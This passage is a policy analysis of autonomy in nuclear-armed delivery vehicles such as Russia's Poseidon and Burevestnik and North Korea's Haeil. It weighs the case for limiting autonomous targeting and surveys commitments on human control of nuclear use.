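Gerasimov's figures of 14,000 km in 15 hours imply an average speed of about 930 km/h. The American modelling gives a cruising speed of roughly 925 km/h, according to Michigan Public's *Russia's nuclear-powered 'Skyfall' missile is dirty and dangerous* (2026). The close match makes the Russian account more believable, though someone inventing the distance could have calculated it from a plausible speed and the 15-hour flight time.

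The missile spent hours flying in loops. The Barents Observer notes that Novaya Zemlya is only about 850 km long, so a 14,000 km flight must have zigzagged around the islands or taken a longer route across northern Russia. Loops are an easier test of navigation than a straight flight of the same length, because the missile keeps passing the same landmarks.

Burevestnik was still in testing in the second half of 2026. After the long flight, Putin said the armed forces still had to work out how to use the missile and build infrastructure for it. In 2024, an analyst studying satellite images had already found a possible launch site next to a warhead store at Vologda. In August 2026, both aircraft that Russia uses to track and record missile tests were at Novaya Zemlya. The Insider's *Russia is preparing another test of its “flying Chornobyl” Burevestnik cruise missile* (2026) describes their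 presence there as a possible sign of a new launch.

Hecla and Kemp doubt that Burevestnik will be especially hard to stop. They see no design feature that would make it less visible to radar than an ordinary cruise missile, its boosters may be visible from space at launch, and it is slow enough to intercept. Its survival would therefore depend heavily on its route, which strengthens the case for live obstacle detection. Autonomy would do more for Burevestnik's survival than for Poseidon's, because Poseidon can hide under a kilometre of water.

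### Haeil

In March 2023, North Korean state media introduced Haeil ("tsunami") as an underwater drone that would slip into enemy waters and destroy ports and groups of warships with a nuclear explosion. It could be launched from a port or a ship, or towed out to sea by a ship. All the figures in the table come from state media, and South Korea's military thought at the time that the North had probably exaggerated.

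| Test | Vehicle | Time under way | Distance claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21–23 March 2023 | Haeil | 59 hours 12 minutes | Not given |
| 25–27 March 2023 | Haeil-1 | 41 hours 27 minutes | 600 km |
| 4–7 April 2023 | Haeil-2 | 71 hours 6 minutes | 1,000 km |
| Announced 19 January 2024 | Haeil-5-23 | Not given | Not given |

The two tests with a stated distance imply an average speed of about 14 km/h, roughly a ninth of Poseidon's reported top speed. North Korea has not disclosed the power source, but such a low speed is consistent with batteries. At that speed, the drone could reach South Korean ports in a couple of days. It would be poorly suited to quick retaliation, but nobody would have to rush the decision to launch it. North Korea showed the drone at a parade in July 2023, but it is unclear whether it has since entered service.

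More recently, on 15 October 2026, North Korea tested the Zam-2.0, a high-speed torpedo. State media reported that it used AI for target detection and guidance, according to The Korea Herald's *N. Korea conducts underwater test of new precision-guided torpedo using AI* (2026), but released no images, according to Sokolin's *North Korea tests new high-precision AI-equipped torpedo* (2026). A torpedo tested on 9 November is due in service in early 2027. The Korea Herald's *N. Korea tests new torpedo, eyes early 2027 deployment* (2026) gives no specifications for it, and it is unclear whether it is related to the Zam-2.0.

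North Korea has not announced a nuclear role for either torpedo, though Kim Jong-un said in June 2026 that the programme to equip the navy with nuclear weapons was on course. A navy that had both a working AI torpedo and a small enough nuclear warhead could in principle combine them into something like the imagined carrier-hunting vehicle. There is no public evidence that anyone in North Korea is trying to do this.

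### What each weapon can do alone

The table sorts the evidence for each ability. "Shown" means that evidence from outside the state supports it.

| Ability | Poseidon | Burevestnik | Haeil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid obstacles | Unknown | Planned manoeuvres: claimed by the state. Reacting to defences: inferred by analysts | Unknown |
| Loiter | Inferred by analysts | Long flight: shown. Waiting for a decision: claimed by the state as a possibility | Long cruise in loops: claimed by the state. Waiting for a decision: unknown |
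| Identify a target | Inferred by analysts that it does not | Unknown | Unknown |
| Be recalled | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

The only entry in the "shown" category is Burevestnik's long flight, and that is endurance rather than autonomy.

Gerasimov said that in the October 2025 test the missile completed all "prescribed" vertical and horizontal manoeuvres, so it was following a planned route. Hecla and Kemp cite informal statements by people close to the Russian military that seem to suggest the software can change the missile's course in response to countermeasures. This would be real obstacle detection, but nobody has published evidence of it, and these people have an interest in making the missile sound unstoppable.

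It is unclear whether Poseidon follows a fixed course or can steer around obstacles. Hruby and Miller thought that avoiding obstacles would require many sensors, a lot of training data and new algorithms, although the reactor could supply plenty of power for the computers. For most of an ocean crossing, the vehicle would have little to avoid except underwater mountains. Avoiding obstacles would be difficult near the coast, where the seabed rises, sonar works poorly in the shallow water, and the vehicle would have to pass ships, wrecks and perhaps nets.

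A Poseidon that stays still in the ocean until it receives a signal, as Boltenkov describes, would count as loitering in the full sense. But an order to start is much easier to deliver than an order to stop. A motionless vehicle could keep an antenna near the surface or rest beside a cable, whereas radio would hardly reach one travelling fast deep under water. Leaders could therefore prevent a strike by withholding the signal, but once they had sent it they might be unable to recall the weapon, as with a missile launched from a silo and unlike a bomber on patrol.

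Hruby and Miller note that Russia's announcement of Burevestnik also raised the possibility of loitering. Hecla and Kemp think the missile could probably fly for tens to hundreds of hours, but not indefinitely. Radiation would gradually weaken the engine and airframe and break down the lubricants. It could also damage the electronics, so the computer and radio needed for a recall could become less reliable the longer the missile flew. Hecla and Kemp also mention that Russia could launch early in a crisis, or keep the missile flying as a kind of Dead Hand in case its leaders were killed. They call both ideas speculative because almost nothing is public about how the missile would receive orders.

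### Does a large warhead imply a preset target?

Hruby and Miller inferred from Poseidon's explosive power that its detonation point is preset, and that it is therefore semi-autonomous. They reasoned that such a powerful weapon is not meant to be precise, whether Russia used it against infrastructure, coastal cities or carrier groups.

This argument is convincing for a city or a harbour, but it doesn't work for a carrier group. A Poseidon travelling at 130 km/h would need about 7.7 hours to cover 1,000 km, and a carrier sailing at 50 km/h could move 385 km in that time.

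A bigger warhead can't make up for that, because the distance at which an explosion does a given amount of damage grows only with about the cube root of its yield. If two megatons could cripple ships within 10 km, 100 megatons, fifty times as much, could do so within about 10 × ∛50, or 37 km. To hit a carrier, Poseidon would need updated coordinates on the way or some ability to find the ship by itself.

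Evidence since 2021 points mostly towards the coastal mission. Nilsen describes the weapon's targets as coastal, and Boltenkov's remark about ships was a single sentence after a longer description of flooded shores. A vehicle travelling at 60 or 70 knots would also be so noisy that it would probably have to slow down to use its sonar. But the newer evidence concerns a reactor, submarines and port facilities, not guidance. Hruby and Miller's inference is therefore still the best available for Poseidon's main mission, but it would not hold if Russia seriously intended to use the weapon against ships at sea.

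A similar argument applies to Burevestnik. According to The New Times (2025), Gerasimov said that its characteristics allow it to hit highly protected targets with "guaranteed accuracy" at any distance. The obvious examples, command bunkers and missile silos, do not move, so hitting them after many hours of flight requires extremely good navigation but no target identification. Haeil's reported tests are also consistent with a preset target, since state media said that the first one ended with a test warhead exploding at a point that represented an enemy port.

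### Nyonoksa and the danger of the reactor

The worst known accident with any of these weapons apparently had nothing to do with software. On 8 August 2019 an explosion at the Nyonoksa test site in northern Russia killed at least five specialists from Rosatom, the state nuclear company. Liang and Karamitsu say the device was a Burevestnik prototype that exploded on an offshore platform. Hecla and Kemp conclude that a team was recovering the missile when a nuclear chain reaction began in its reactor. Hecla told reporters that the reactor may have restarted as the team hauled the missile up from the seabed.

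The evidence for a reactor accident is strong but circumstantial. Russia's weather service reported short-lived products of nuclear fission in the air at nearby Severodvinsk and later deleted the statement. Doctors told the media that injured staff were contaminated with radioactive caesium. US intelligence statements support this explanation. Russian monitoring stations that might have detected the plume went offline over the following week.

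The missile had already finished its flight, so better navigation or target identification would not have helped the people on the platform. The Nyonoksa accident also makes recall look less attractive for such a weapon. A Burevestnik that obeyed an order to turn back would still have to come down somewhere, and a crew would then have to approach a reactor that had been running minutes earlier. The designers of Project Pluto had no good solution to this problem in the 1960s. Hruby and Miller wanted any autonomous system on Burevestnik to be able to fail safely, but it is hard to think of a place where it could.

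Even a perfect flight releases radioactivity. Hecla and Kemp estimate that the reactor needs about 4.3 megawatts to cruise and makes more than about 5 terabecquerels of radioactive gas in the air for every megawatt-hour. (A terabecquerel is a trillion radioactive decays per second.) A 15-hour flight would produce roughly 320 terabecquerels (4.3 × 15 × 5). Nearly all of the gas is a form of argon that loses half its radioactivity in under two hours, so little would remain after a day. The estimate leaves out material that leaks from the fuel or wears off the engine, and this material could be more harmful.

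Hecla and Kemp also warn that during a test, a neighbouring country might shoot down the missile to protect its population from fallout or a crash, and Russia might take that as an attack. A rule that kept humans in charge of targeting would not remove any of these dangers. They are reasons to oppose nuclear propulsion in the air, and would apply equally to a missile with a fixed course and the simplest software.

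### Possible Chinese systems

China has not said whether it intends to use autonomy in its nuclear weapons, and claims about specific vehicles are speculative. Hruby and Miller found some evidence of AI for autonomy in the HSU-001, a very large underwater vehicle, in the GJ-11 stealth drone and in several cruise missiles. They included these because the work might be useful for both conventional and nuclear weapons, a much weaker reason than evidence of a nuclear role. They also report wide speculation that the DF-ZF, a missile-launched manoeuvring glide vehicle, could carry a nuclear warhead and be partly autonomous, though Chinese officials had confirmed neither.

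The HSU-001 would be an autonomous nuclear delivery system only if it carried a nuclear warhead and its software did more than steer, and both are guesses. Large uncrewed submarines have many conventional uses, such as surveillance and laying mines, so size alone is not a reason to suspect a nuclear mission.

China may also be interested in nuclear-powered aircraft. Hecla and Kemp note that most of the current literature on uncrewed versions comes from Chinese researchers. The papers published between 2018 and 2026 discuss uses such as intelligence gathering and fast, high-altitude flight. They all rely on calculations and none refers to an experiment, so they are evidence of interest in long endurance, but not of a Chinese weapon like the Burevestnik.

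## The argument for limiting autonomy in nuclear delivery

Open sources do not settle how much Poseidon, Burevestnik or Haeil can do alone, so the argument for a limit can't rest on the record of any existing weapon. It rests on more general claims about software, nuclear risk and how rival governments react to each other. Hruby and Miller make most of these claims, and Horowitz and colleagues add several more. Put together, the argument has four premises:

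1. Autonomous software fails in ways that developers cannot rule out by testing it in advance.
2. A single nuclear error is intolerable, so the failure rates that armies accept for conventional weapons are no guide.
3. A weapon that manoeuvres or waits is hard for an opponent to interpret, and the opponent may assume the worst.
4. The benefits are small, or states can get them by other means.

If all this is true, states should limit autonomy in nuclear delivery. Hruby and Miller want governments to consider a ban that would last until the technology is better understood and proven, but would allow some semi-autonomous weapons. Because the argument weighs dangers against benefits, it can still hold if there are some exceptions to its premises. But if the benefits turn out to be large, it holds only if the dangers are larger.

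Most published opinion favors caution. For *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025), Herbert Lin used a chatbot to search for writing on the subject since 2022 and found mostly negative views. This is a rough measure, and Lin left out articles by the US military or about its opinions, which might be more enthusiastic.

### Faults that testing misses

Horowitz and colleagues consider error-free software unrealistic outside extremely narrow applications. They cite the American space shuttle as an exception, since NASA eliminated errors by having teams of engineers check its roughly 500,000 lines of code. The F-35 fighter has more than 20 million lines. An uncrewed bomber that flies, waits and replans its route would probably need an amount of code closer to the fighter's than to the shuttle's.

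Besides bugs, complex systems have what the sociologist Charles Perrow called "normal accidents", in which components interact in a way nobody expected. Automation can make these accidents worse because one action triggers the next too quickly for people to step in.

Developers also cannot rehearse a nuclear war. They can test a weapon against jamming or a damaged sensor, but they have to guess which of these problems would occur together. Horowitz and colleagues worry that software for advising leaders could work well in peacetime and lead them to trust it too much in a crisis. Operators could come to trust a weapon in the same way after a thousand patrols without incident, but those patrols would be weak evidence of how it would behave on the first day of a war.

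The main objection to a limit is that people fail too, and automation has often made dangerous work safer. Horowitz and colleagues credit it with much of the improvement in airline safety, and machines do not get tired or distracted. Armed forces also have strong reasons to be careful. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026), Horowitz argues that they want their systems to work and like to have full control over weapons of mass destruction. The difficulty of validating AI is already a key obstacle to its adoption in the American military, and SIPRI lists unreliable output, cyberattacks and poor data among the things that could slow its use in the nuclear field. On this view, a formal limit is unnecessary because states will not deploy weapons they can't trust.

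But airliners became safe over many millions of flights in ordinary conditions, as investigators studied the crashes. Nuclear weapons have no comparable record, and hopefully never will. Military caution is not guaranteed either. Horowitz expects most countries to avoid uncrewed nuclear weapons that would reduce their control, but calls Russia "admittedly a large caveat".

Human supervision does not reliably correct a machine's mistakes. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported five American missile launches with the highest level of confidence. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, had "a funny feeling" and reported a malfunction, although he put the odds of a real attack at 50/50. In 2003, operators of American Patriot air-defence missiles in the Iraq war had the final say over firing and still shot down two friendly aircraft. Army investigators found a culture of "trusting the system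 without question". Neither case involved a nuclear delivery system, but both suggest that it is risky to depend on someone noticing a machine's mistake within minutes. By contrast, planners can choose a preset target slowly and check each other's work.

The premise is therefore strong for software that picks targets, because its test conditions differ most from war. It is weaker for software that keeps a vehicle on course, because developers can test much of this software on long unarmed trips.

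### The cost of one error

Armies can accept the loss of a cheap drone that hits the wrong object, but a nuclear weapon that did so could kill hundreds of thousands of people and start a war that leaves no time to correct the software. The Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* discusses language models that advise on nuclear decisions and concludes that "such unpredictability cannot be tolerated in nuclear operations". Its reasoning applies at least as well to software that guides a warhead.

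Some people who otherwise favour military AI also support limiting autonomy in nuclear delivery. In *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, Peters (2026), of the conservative Heritage Foundation, recommends using language models to study how conflicts escalate. But he thinks that reducing human involvement in launch decisions and their execution would probably do more harm than good.

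Taken literally, however, the premise that even a small chance of a nuclear error is intolerable would rule out keeping nuclear weapons at all. Crewed bombers have crashed with hydrogen bombs on board, and the Arms Control Association points out that the few people with authority to order nuclear use might behave irrationally. Nuclear weapons must also always be ready for a legitimate order and never go off without one. The political scientist Scott Sagan, whom Horowitz and colleagues cite, calls this the "always-never dilemma" and thinks it is effectively impossible to achieve both goals. A force that is too cautious to retaliate could invite the attack it is supposed to deter.

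Suppose autonomy strengthens deterrence and so lowers the yearly chance of a nuclear attack by *d*, but raises the yearly chance of nuclear war through a fault or a misunderstanding by *e*. If both wars would do the same harm *H*, autonomy reduces the expected harm whenever *dH* is greater than *eH*. *H* cancels out, so the comparison depends only on whether *d* is greater than *e*. The horror of nuclear war is therefore not by itself an argument against autonomy, because preventing nuclear war is also the main argument for it.

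The remaining part of the premise is a demand for much better evidence. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that *e* is below one in 10,000 a year would take about 30,000 years of operation without such a war, by the rule of thumb used earlier for false alarms. Simulations could provide some of this evidence, but only if they resemble a real nuclear crisis, which nobody can confirm. Horowitz and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to estimate "how safe is safe enough".

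Nobody can measure *d* either, so someone has to decide which side carries the burden of proof. There is a good case for putting it on the state that wants the new weapon, because states have avoided nuclear war so far with their existing forces, though perhaps partly by luck, and a mistaken nuclear strike cannot be undone.

### Weapons that are hard to interpret

During a crisis, the imagined uncrewed bomber is circling over the sea 2,000 km from its target when the other side's radar operators see it turn towards their coast. It could be flying the next leg of its patrol, avoiding a storm, responding to a fault or attacking. The operators cannot ask a pilot, and if the radio link is down, the bomber's owner may not know either. Hruby and Miller expect that an opponent who cannot predict how a weapon will attack is more likely to assume the worst and escalate. They think this unpredictability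 tends to cancel out any stabilising benefits.

Horowitz and colleagues distinguish accidental from inadvertent escalation. In accidental escalation, a state does something it never intended, for example when a fault sends a bomber across a border. In inadvertent escalation, a state acts deliberately but doesn't realise it is crossing an opponent's red line, for example when leaders order a bomber to wait somewhere they consider harmless. Better software can prevent such a fault, but it can't identify the opponent's red lines for leaders.

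Hruby and Miller cite the RAND researchers Edward Geist and Andrew Lohn, who observed that AI for tracking missiles only has to seem capable to be destabilising. By the same reasoning, a government that thinks Poseidon underwater weapons may already be lying off its ports could put its forces on alert even if none are there.

A slow weapon could still be on its way to its target after a ceasefire. Horowitz and colleagues estimate that Russia's Poseidon would need over ten hours to reach New York, even from near Bermuda. If Russia said that it had recalled the weapon, or that it had been unable to, the Americans would have to take its word.

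A defender of autonomy can answer that bombers have always been ambiguous and are valuable partly for that reason. The United States kept nuclear bombers in the air for years, and the Soviet Union did not attack them. A long-endurance drone could give leaders more ways to signal resolve, and an opponent who sees one take off has hours to ask questions, compared with half an hour for a ballistic missile. *Will Emerging Technology Cause Nuclear War?* (Kroenig, 2021) argues more broadly that the effect of new technology on stability depends on geopolitics, and that its adoption by the United States, its allies and partners would probably reinforce the present stability.

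Kroenig's argument might convince American officials, but officials in Moscow and Beijing would have to interpret the weapon, and they are unlikely to find American ownership reassuring. Signalling also works best when the other side can see and roughly predict the weapon, but those qualities make it harder for the weapon to get past defences. A state that wants one weapon to do both will have to give up some of one to get the other.

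A more serious weakness is that much of the ambiguity has little to do with AI. A cruise missile on a winding course that people planned in advance is as hard for the target country to predict as one that chooses its own course, and a remotely piloted bomber is as puzzling on radar as an autonomous one. The premise therefore supports limits on waiting near an opponent's territory and on very long journeys more than limits on software. Autonomy does add the worry that the owner may not know what the weapon will do next and so cannot honestly reassure anyone.

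### The case against a limit

The best argument for autonomy is that it could make a second strike more secure. Horowitz thinks states with few nuclear platforms could gain the most from uncrewed ones that stay in the air or at sea for months, because crewed platforms have to return to base more often.

Suppose a country has three missile submarines and keeps one at sea at all times. If an attacker is sure to destroy the two in port and has a 30 per cent chance of destroying the one on patrol, the country has a 70 per cent chance of being able to retaliate. If uncrewed vessels with the same weapons could spend twice as long at sea, two would usually be on patrol. If their losses were independent, the chance of losing both would be 0.3², or 9 per cent, and the country's chance of being able to retaliate would rise to 91 per cent. A shared software fault, or a new sensor that detects both vessels,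 would shrink the gain. Even a smaller improvement could matter in a crisis, because leaders who are sure they can retaliate have less reason to fire at the first warning or to give field commanders the authority to launch.

Autonomy could also help weapons get through missile defences. Defences that could never stop a full attack might still stop the few missiles that survive a first strike, which worries countries with small arsenals. A weapon that reacts to radars and interceptors in flight could make a small force credible without a large build-up. According to Saalman, China's November 2025 arms control white paper lists missile penetration and survivability among the aims of the country's nuclear force. The white paper doesn't present autonomy as the way to achieve them.

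A third benefit is that a country might need fewer or smaller warheads. Hruby and Miller suggest this for weapons that locate targets more precisely, and Serim (2025), in *Drone Technology and the Future of Nuclear Weapons*, adds that it could reduce unintended damage and perhaps maintenance costs. If each warhead has a 50 per cent chance of getting through and hitting its target, planners who want 90 per cent confidence must assign four to each target, since three give only 88 per cent and four give about 94 (1 − 0.5⁴). If each has a 90 per cent chance, one is enough. Greater accuracy also reduces the yield needed, because under the cube-root rule for blast damage, halving the miss distance allows a warhead with an eighth of the yield.

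A limit that ignored these benefits would deserve little support, but a weapon doesn't always need much autonomy to provide them. Better navigation makes a weapon more accurate against a silo, and the target can still be preset. Serim notes that drones without nuclear warheads could clear the way for other weapons by deceiving or disabling air defences. A 2018 Tsinghua University report, cited by Saalman, lists stronger missile silos as one way to protect a second-strike capability from AI. Large nuclear powers can also protect that capability by keeping enough crewed submarines at sea.

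For Poseidon, Horowitz and colleagues judge the gain to be marginal. The weapon can destroy a port but not a command centre or missile field far inland, so Russia would still need its missiles for most of its targets. Its reported warhead is also so big that the United States would be unlikely to see a strike on land as limited. They add that an underwater weapon could do much more against a country whose important targets are mostly on the coast.

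A more secure second strike may also lead leaders to take more risks in smaller conflicts, because they feel safe from nuclear attack. Horowitz and colleagues mention this idea, which is known as the "stability-instability paradox". Each of the main effects of autonomy can be either stabilizing or destabilizing.

| What the weapon can do | How this could be stabilising | How this could be destabilising |
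|---|---|---|
| Patrol for weeks | The owner is surer of retaliating and has less reason to fire on warning | The opponent cannot tell a patrol from the start of an attack |
| Evade missile defences | A small arsenal is enough to deter | The opponent buys more defences or more weapons |
| Find mobile launchers or ships | Fewer and smaller warheads can do the same job | The opponent fears losing its arsenal and may fire first |
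| Travel for many hours | Leaders can change their minds, if recall works | The weapon may arrive after a ceasefire |

People can be optimistic about AI and still support a limit. Jessica Cox and Heather Williams argued in *The Unavoidable Technology* (2021) that AI can strengthen nuclear stability. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) cites their work for the claim that AI could make early warning more accurate, which doesn't require autonomy in the weapon. Hruby and Miller report that Cox and Williams also suggested banning or limiting fully autonomous nuclear weapons that nobody can recall or redirect in a crisis. The two pairs disagree partly about which weapons a limit should cover.

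### States that fear for their arsenals

The claim that the benefits are small is most convincing for a state that already has a secure second strike. Horowitz and colleagues argued in 2019 that the less secure a country feels, the more attractive autonomy becomes, and Horowitz repeated the point in 2026.

Suppose an insecure state believes its rival may attack because the rival could destroy the state's whole arsenal on the ground. It puts the yearly chance of attack at 1 per cent and thinks autonomous weapons would cut it to 0.5 per cent. If the weapons add a 0.1 per cent chance of accidental war, the state still expects its total risk to fall by 0.4 percentage points. A secure state that puts the chance of attack at 0.02 per cent can reduce its risk by at most 0.02 points, a fifth of the risk the weapons would add. These figures are invented, but two states with the same weapons, the same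 fault rate and the same horror of nuclear war can reach opposite decisions if they differ enough in how vulnerable they feel.

American and Russian statements fit this pattern. In 2016 General Robin Rand, the head of the US Air Force's Global Strike Command, said of the B-21's nuclear mission, "I like the man in the loop." In 2012 a Russian air force general said that Russia could field an uncrewed nuclear bomber in the 2040s. Horowitz connects Russia's interest in uncrewed submarines and bombers with its sense that its conventional forces are weaker than America's. Horowitz also predicts that automation might tempt North Korea and perhaps Pakistan, but does not report a programme in either country.

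Horowitz and colleagues report that, in early warning, Chinese officials worried more about missing a real attack than about a false alarm, while American officials had the opposite priority. A country that thinks it might lose its arsenal to a surprise attack can reasonably decide that failing to react is the worse mistake.

Besides fearing foreign attack, an authoritarian leader may worry that a bomber crew or a submarine captain will disobey, or even join a coup. Horowitz and colleagues point out that such a government might automate its nuclear forces so that a small number of trusted people can keep control. This would benefit the leader but would not make a foreign attack less likely.

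When an insecure state weighs the extra security from autonomous nuclear delivery against the risk of an accident, it leaves out the effects on other states. Its rival and neighbours would share the risk but get none of the extra security. The rival may also respond with better submarine-hunting or autonomous weapons of its own, which would reduce the first state's gain and add a second source of accidents. A decision that makes sense for one government can therefore put everyone in more danger, which is the best reason for states to reach an agreement instead of each deciding alone.

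It also makes an agreement hard to reach, because the states most willing to sign are those that would give up the least. Lawfare observes that national promises of restraint depend on time and circumstance, and that the US military feels little need for autonomous nuclear weapons partly because it doesn't see other nuclear powers building them. Poseidon could change that view if it turns out to be more autonomous than it seems. A limit would probably last longer if the insecure states also had a reason to feel more secure, such as restraint in missile defence.

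### If the software becomes highly reliable

Basing a limit on the assumption that AI will stay unreliable would be unwise. Horowitz cites a 2017 survey in which the average AI researcher expected AI to take about 45 years to be able to do mathematical research by itself. By autumn 2026, AI was solving famous open problems in mathematics. Horowitz and colleagues were describing the software of 2019 when they judged machine learning too immature for high-risk tasks without human control.

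AI's progress in mathematics does not carry over directly to weapons, because a computer can check each step of a proof, but there is no comparable way to confirm that a shape under the trees is a missile launcher. Better AI could still help a great deal by finding bugs in guidance software, inventing harder tests and coping with situations that would defeat an older classifier. The premise about testing therefore becomes weaker as AI improves, and it may eventually matter little for obstacle avoidance.

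The transition to autonomous systems could be the most dangerous time. Horowitz describes three stages in the use of a new technology. People first trust it too much, then too little after it disappoints them, and finally about as much as it deserves. Accidents are less likely if progress is rapid, because the software improves, or slow, because armed forces wait to deploy it. The danger is greatest in between, when the software is impressive enough for governments to deploy but still has serious safety flaws. Reaching the final stage takes experience, which operators can easily get with navigation but hardly at all with finding launchers during a nuclear war.

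If the software made almost no mistakes, the premise that one nuclear error is intolerable would no longer justify a ban by itself, because a state could argue that the gain in deterrence outweighed the added risk. The premise would still justify a very high standard of proof, including evidence that the error rate stays low when an opponent with equally good AI is trying to deceive the weapon.

Reliable software can also carry out a bad instruction perfectly. If the uncrewed bomber is set to attack when it loses its communications link, flawless navigation and target identification make it more likely that a broken antenna will start a war. The intolerable consequences of an error therefore remain a reason for people to choose the target and set a safe default, however good the software becomes.

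More reliable software would hardly weaken the premise about misinterpretation, because an opponent cannot inspect the software and so cannot tell how reliable it is. Even an opponent who knew that the bomber never malfunctioned would not know what its owner had told it to do. The risk of misinterpretation alone is enough to support limits on waiting near another nuclear state or sending slow weapons that nobody can recall.

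Better software makes the problem worse for weapons that hunt mobile launchers, because a reliable weapon threatens the opponent's ability to retaliate, while an unreliable one threatens mostly bystanders. Horowitz and colleagues doubt that anyone could find a whole force of launchers quickly enough, and point out that even one surviving weapon could destroy a city, which should deter an attacker. But they warn that a state that merely believes its arsenal is vulnerable might put its forces on higher alert or allow local commanders to launch, and either change would make war by mistake more likely. Horowitz adds that these dangers grow if AI and related technologies advance faster than most experts assumed.

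Better software would also increase the benefits of autonomy, which could weaken the claim that those benefits are small, especially for states with few weapons. That would strengthen the case for letting a weapon with a preset target steer around obstacles, because such a weapon can reassure its owner without searching for the other side's launchers. It would do much less to justify a weapon that chooses its own target, because improving that weapon would give the other side more to fear.

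## Where a limit could be drawn and how it could be checked

Software that chooses a target is more dangerous than software that steers around a rock, so a useful limit has to separate the two. Existing promises, American plans and researchers' proposals suggest five possible rules:

- Human decision: only people may decide to use a nuclear weapon.
- Crew: no uncrewed aircraft or vessel may carry nuclear weapons. Missiles are exempt.
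- Preset target: people choose the target before launch, and the weapon cannot change it.
- Recall: people must be able to call back any nuclear weapon that loiters.
- No full autonomy: states ban fully autonomous nuclear weapons but allow some semi-autonomous ones.

Several nuclear states have promised that humans will keep making the decision. The United States plans to put a crew on its new bomber. Preset targets are normal practice, though Granit may be an exception, but no nuclear state seems to have promised to keep using them. Jessica Cox and Heather Williams proposed the recall rule, while Hruby and Miller favour the ban on full autonomy.

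### Promises about the decision to use

In a joint paper for the 2022 review of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), the United States, Britain and France promised to keep people in control of all actions critical to informing and executing a decision on nuclear use. The American Nuclear Posture Review used similar words a few months later. Britain also promised, in its 2022 defence AI strategy, to keep its nuclear weapons under human political control at all times. Taken literally, "at all times" would include a missile's flight, when nobody can control it, so the British government presumably meant the decision to launch.

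General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, repeated the American promise to the Senate in March 2025. But the Trump administration published no posture review that year, and Saalman considers it unclear whether the 2022 wording is still policy, although nobody has explicitly overturned it.

In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* describes this as an agreement never to give AI the authority to initiate a launch, but the leaders' statement was less specific. China has not explained what it means by human control. Neither China nor India has endorsed the Blueprint for Action, a 2024 declaration by 63 countries that emphasises human control over nuclear use. Russia does not appear to have made a comparable promise.

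In the United States, section 1638 of the defence act for the 2025 fiscal year calls for a human in the loop for nuclear decisions, according to AI Frontiers. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft of the 2027 act that would go further, by forbidding the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) notes that members of both parties had sought such a ban since 2023. As of mid-October, the ban was not yet law. The full House had passed its own version of the act, but the Senate's had only got through committee, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026).

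The UN General Assembly has also addressed the subject, though its resolutions do not bind states. In December 2025 it adopted one on the risks of integrating AI into nuclear command, control and communications, which mostly concerns what happens before launch. Another 163 states supported a resolution on autonomous weapons in general, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. At separate talks in Geneva in November 2026, states agreed to keep talking but made no firm commitment to restrict such weapons, as Arab News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports.

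### What the promises leave open

Suppose a president orders an attack on enemy aircraft carriers, and a submarine releases the imagined carrier-hunting vehicle. Three days later, its software selects a ship and detonates the warhead. Even if the ship turns out to be a tanker, the president has arguably kept every promise described above, because a person decided to use a nuclear weapon. The American think tank CNAS (2023) warned that semi-autonomous or fully autonomous nuclear weapons remain possible despite such commitments.

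A stricter reading of "executing" a decision would include the weapon's flight, but American officials have argued against this kind of interpretation for other weapons. Horowitz, who helped draft the Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons, avoids the word "loop" because it falsely implies that people oversee a weapon continuously from launch to impact, which technical and operational limits make nearly impossible. A State Department advisory board similarly objected to the term "human control" in 2023 because people launch precision-guided weapons but usually do not supervise them all the way to the target.

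Both objections were about conventional weapons. Saalman explains that the Pentagon requires "human judgment" over the use of these weapons and reserves "human control" for nuclear decisions. But a nuclear missile is no easier to supervise in flight than a conventional one, so "human control" can hardly mean control until impact. Having two standards could also cause problems for aircraft and missiles that can carry either kind of warhead.

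The Senate committee's draft might reach further because it mentions detonation as well as launch. Software that recognises a ship and then sets off a warhead could be said to decide on detonation. But an ordinary warhead's fuse also sets it off automatically, for example at a certain height, and people don't regard that as a machine's decision. The law would have to distinguish a fuse that carries out a human choice of target from software that chooses the target.

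China has used broader language. In a December 2021 position paper for the United Nations, it called for "relevant weapon systems" to be under human control and for efforts to ensure "human suspension at any time". This is close to a recall rule, and it covers what the weapon does as well as the decision to use it. However, China did not specify which weapons were relevant, and it is hard to see how anyone could suspend a ballistic missile in flight. The American promises name nuclear weapons, which the Chinese paper does not, but they are mainly about the decision to use them. A joint statement combining the two approaches would be a real advance on the one from 2024.

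### Two pilots in the B-21

The United States plans to use the B-21 bomber's autonomy only for conventional missions, which is the closest thing to a rule requiring a crew on nuclear missions. Hruby and Miller wrote in 2021 that no American statement had indicated a plan to put autonomy into nuclear delivery vehicles.

On 9 July 2026 the Air Force confirmed that the B-21 bomber will have a crew of two pilots. According to D'Urso (2026), in *U.S. Air Force Confirms Two-Pilot Crew For B-21 Raider*, this ended a debate that had become public in late 2025, when reports revealed that General Thomas Bussiere, a former head of Global Strike Command, had recommended replacing one pilot with a weapons officer, which would still have kept two people on board.

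The B-21 bomber may still be able to fly without its two pilots. The U.S. Air Force's official fact sheet, *B-21 Raider*, describes the aircraft as nuclear capable and "designed to accommodate manned or unmanned operations". TWZ's *USAF Decides Against Flying B-21 Raiders With Just One Pilot* adds that the original requirements included at least a desire for an optionally piloted mode, or a way to add one quickly. The U.S. Air Force's *Air force announces B-21 Raider crew complement* says a two-pilot crew best supports the aircraft's "mission profile", without singling out nuclear missions. The crew decision makes an uncrewed nuclear mission look even less likely, but it is a staffing decision that the Air Force could reverse by itself.

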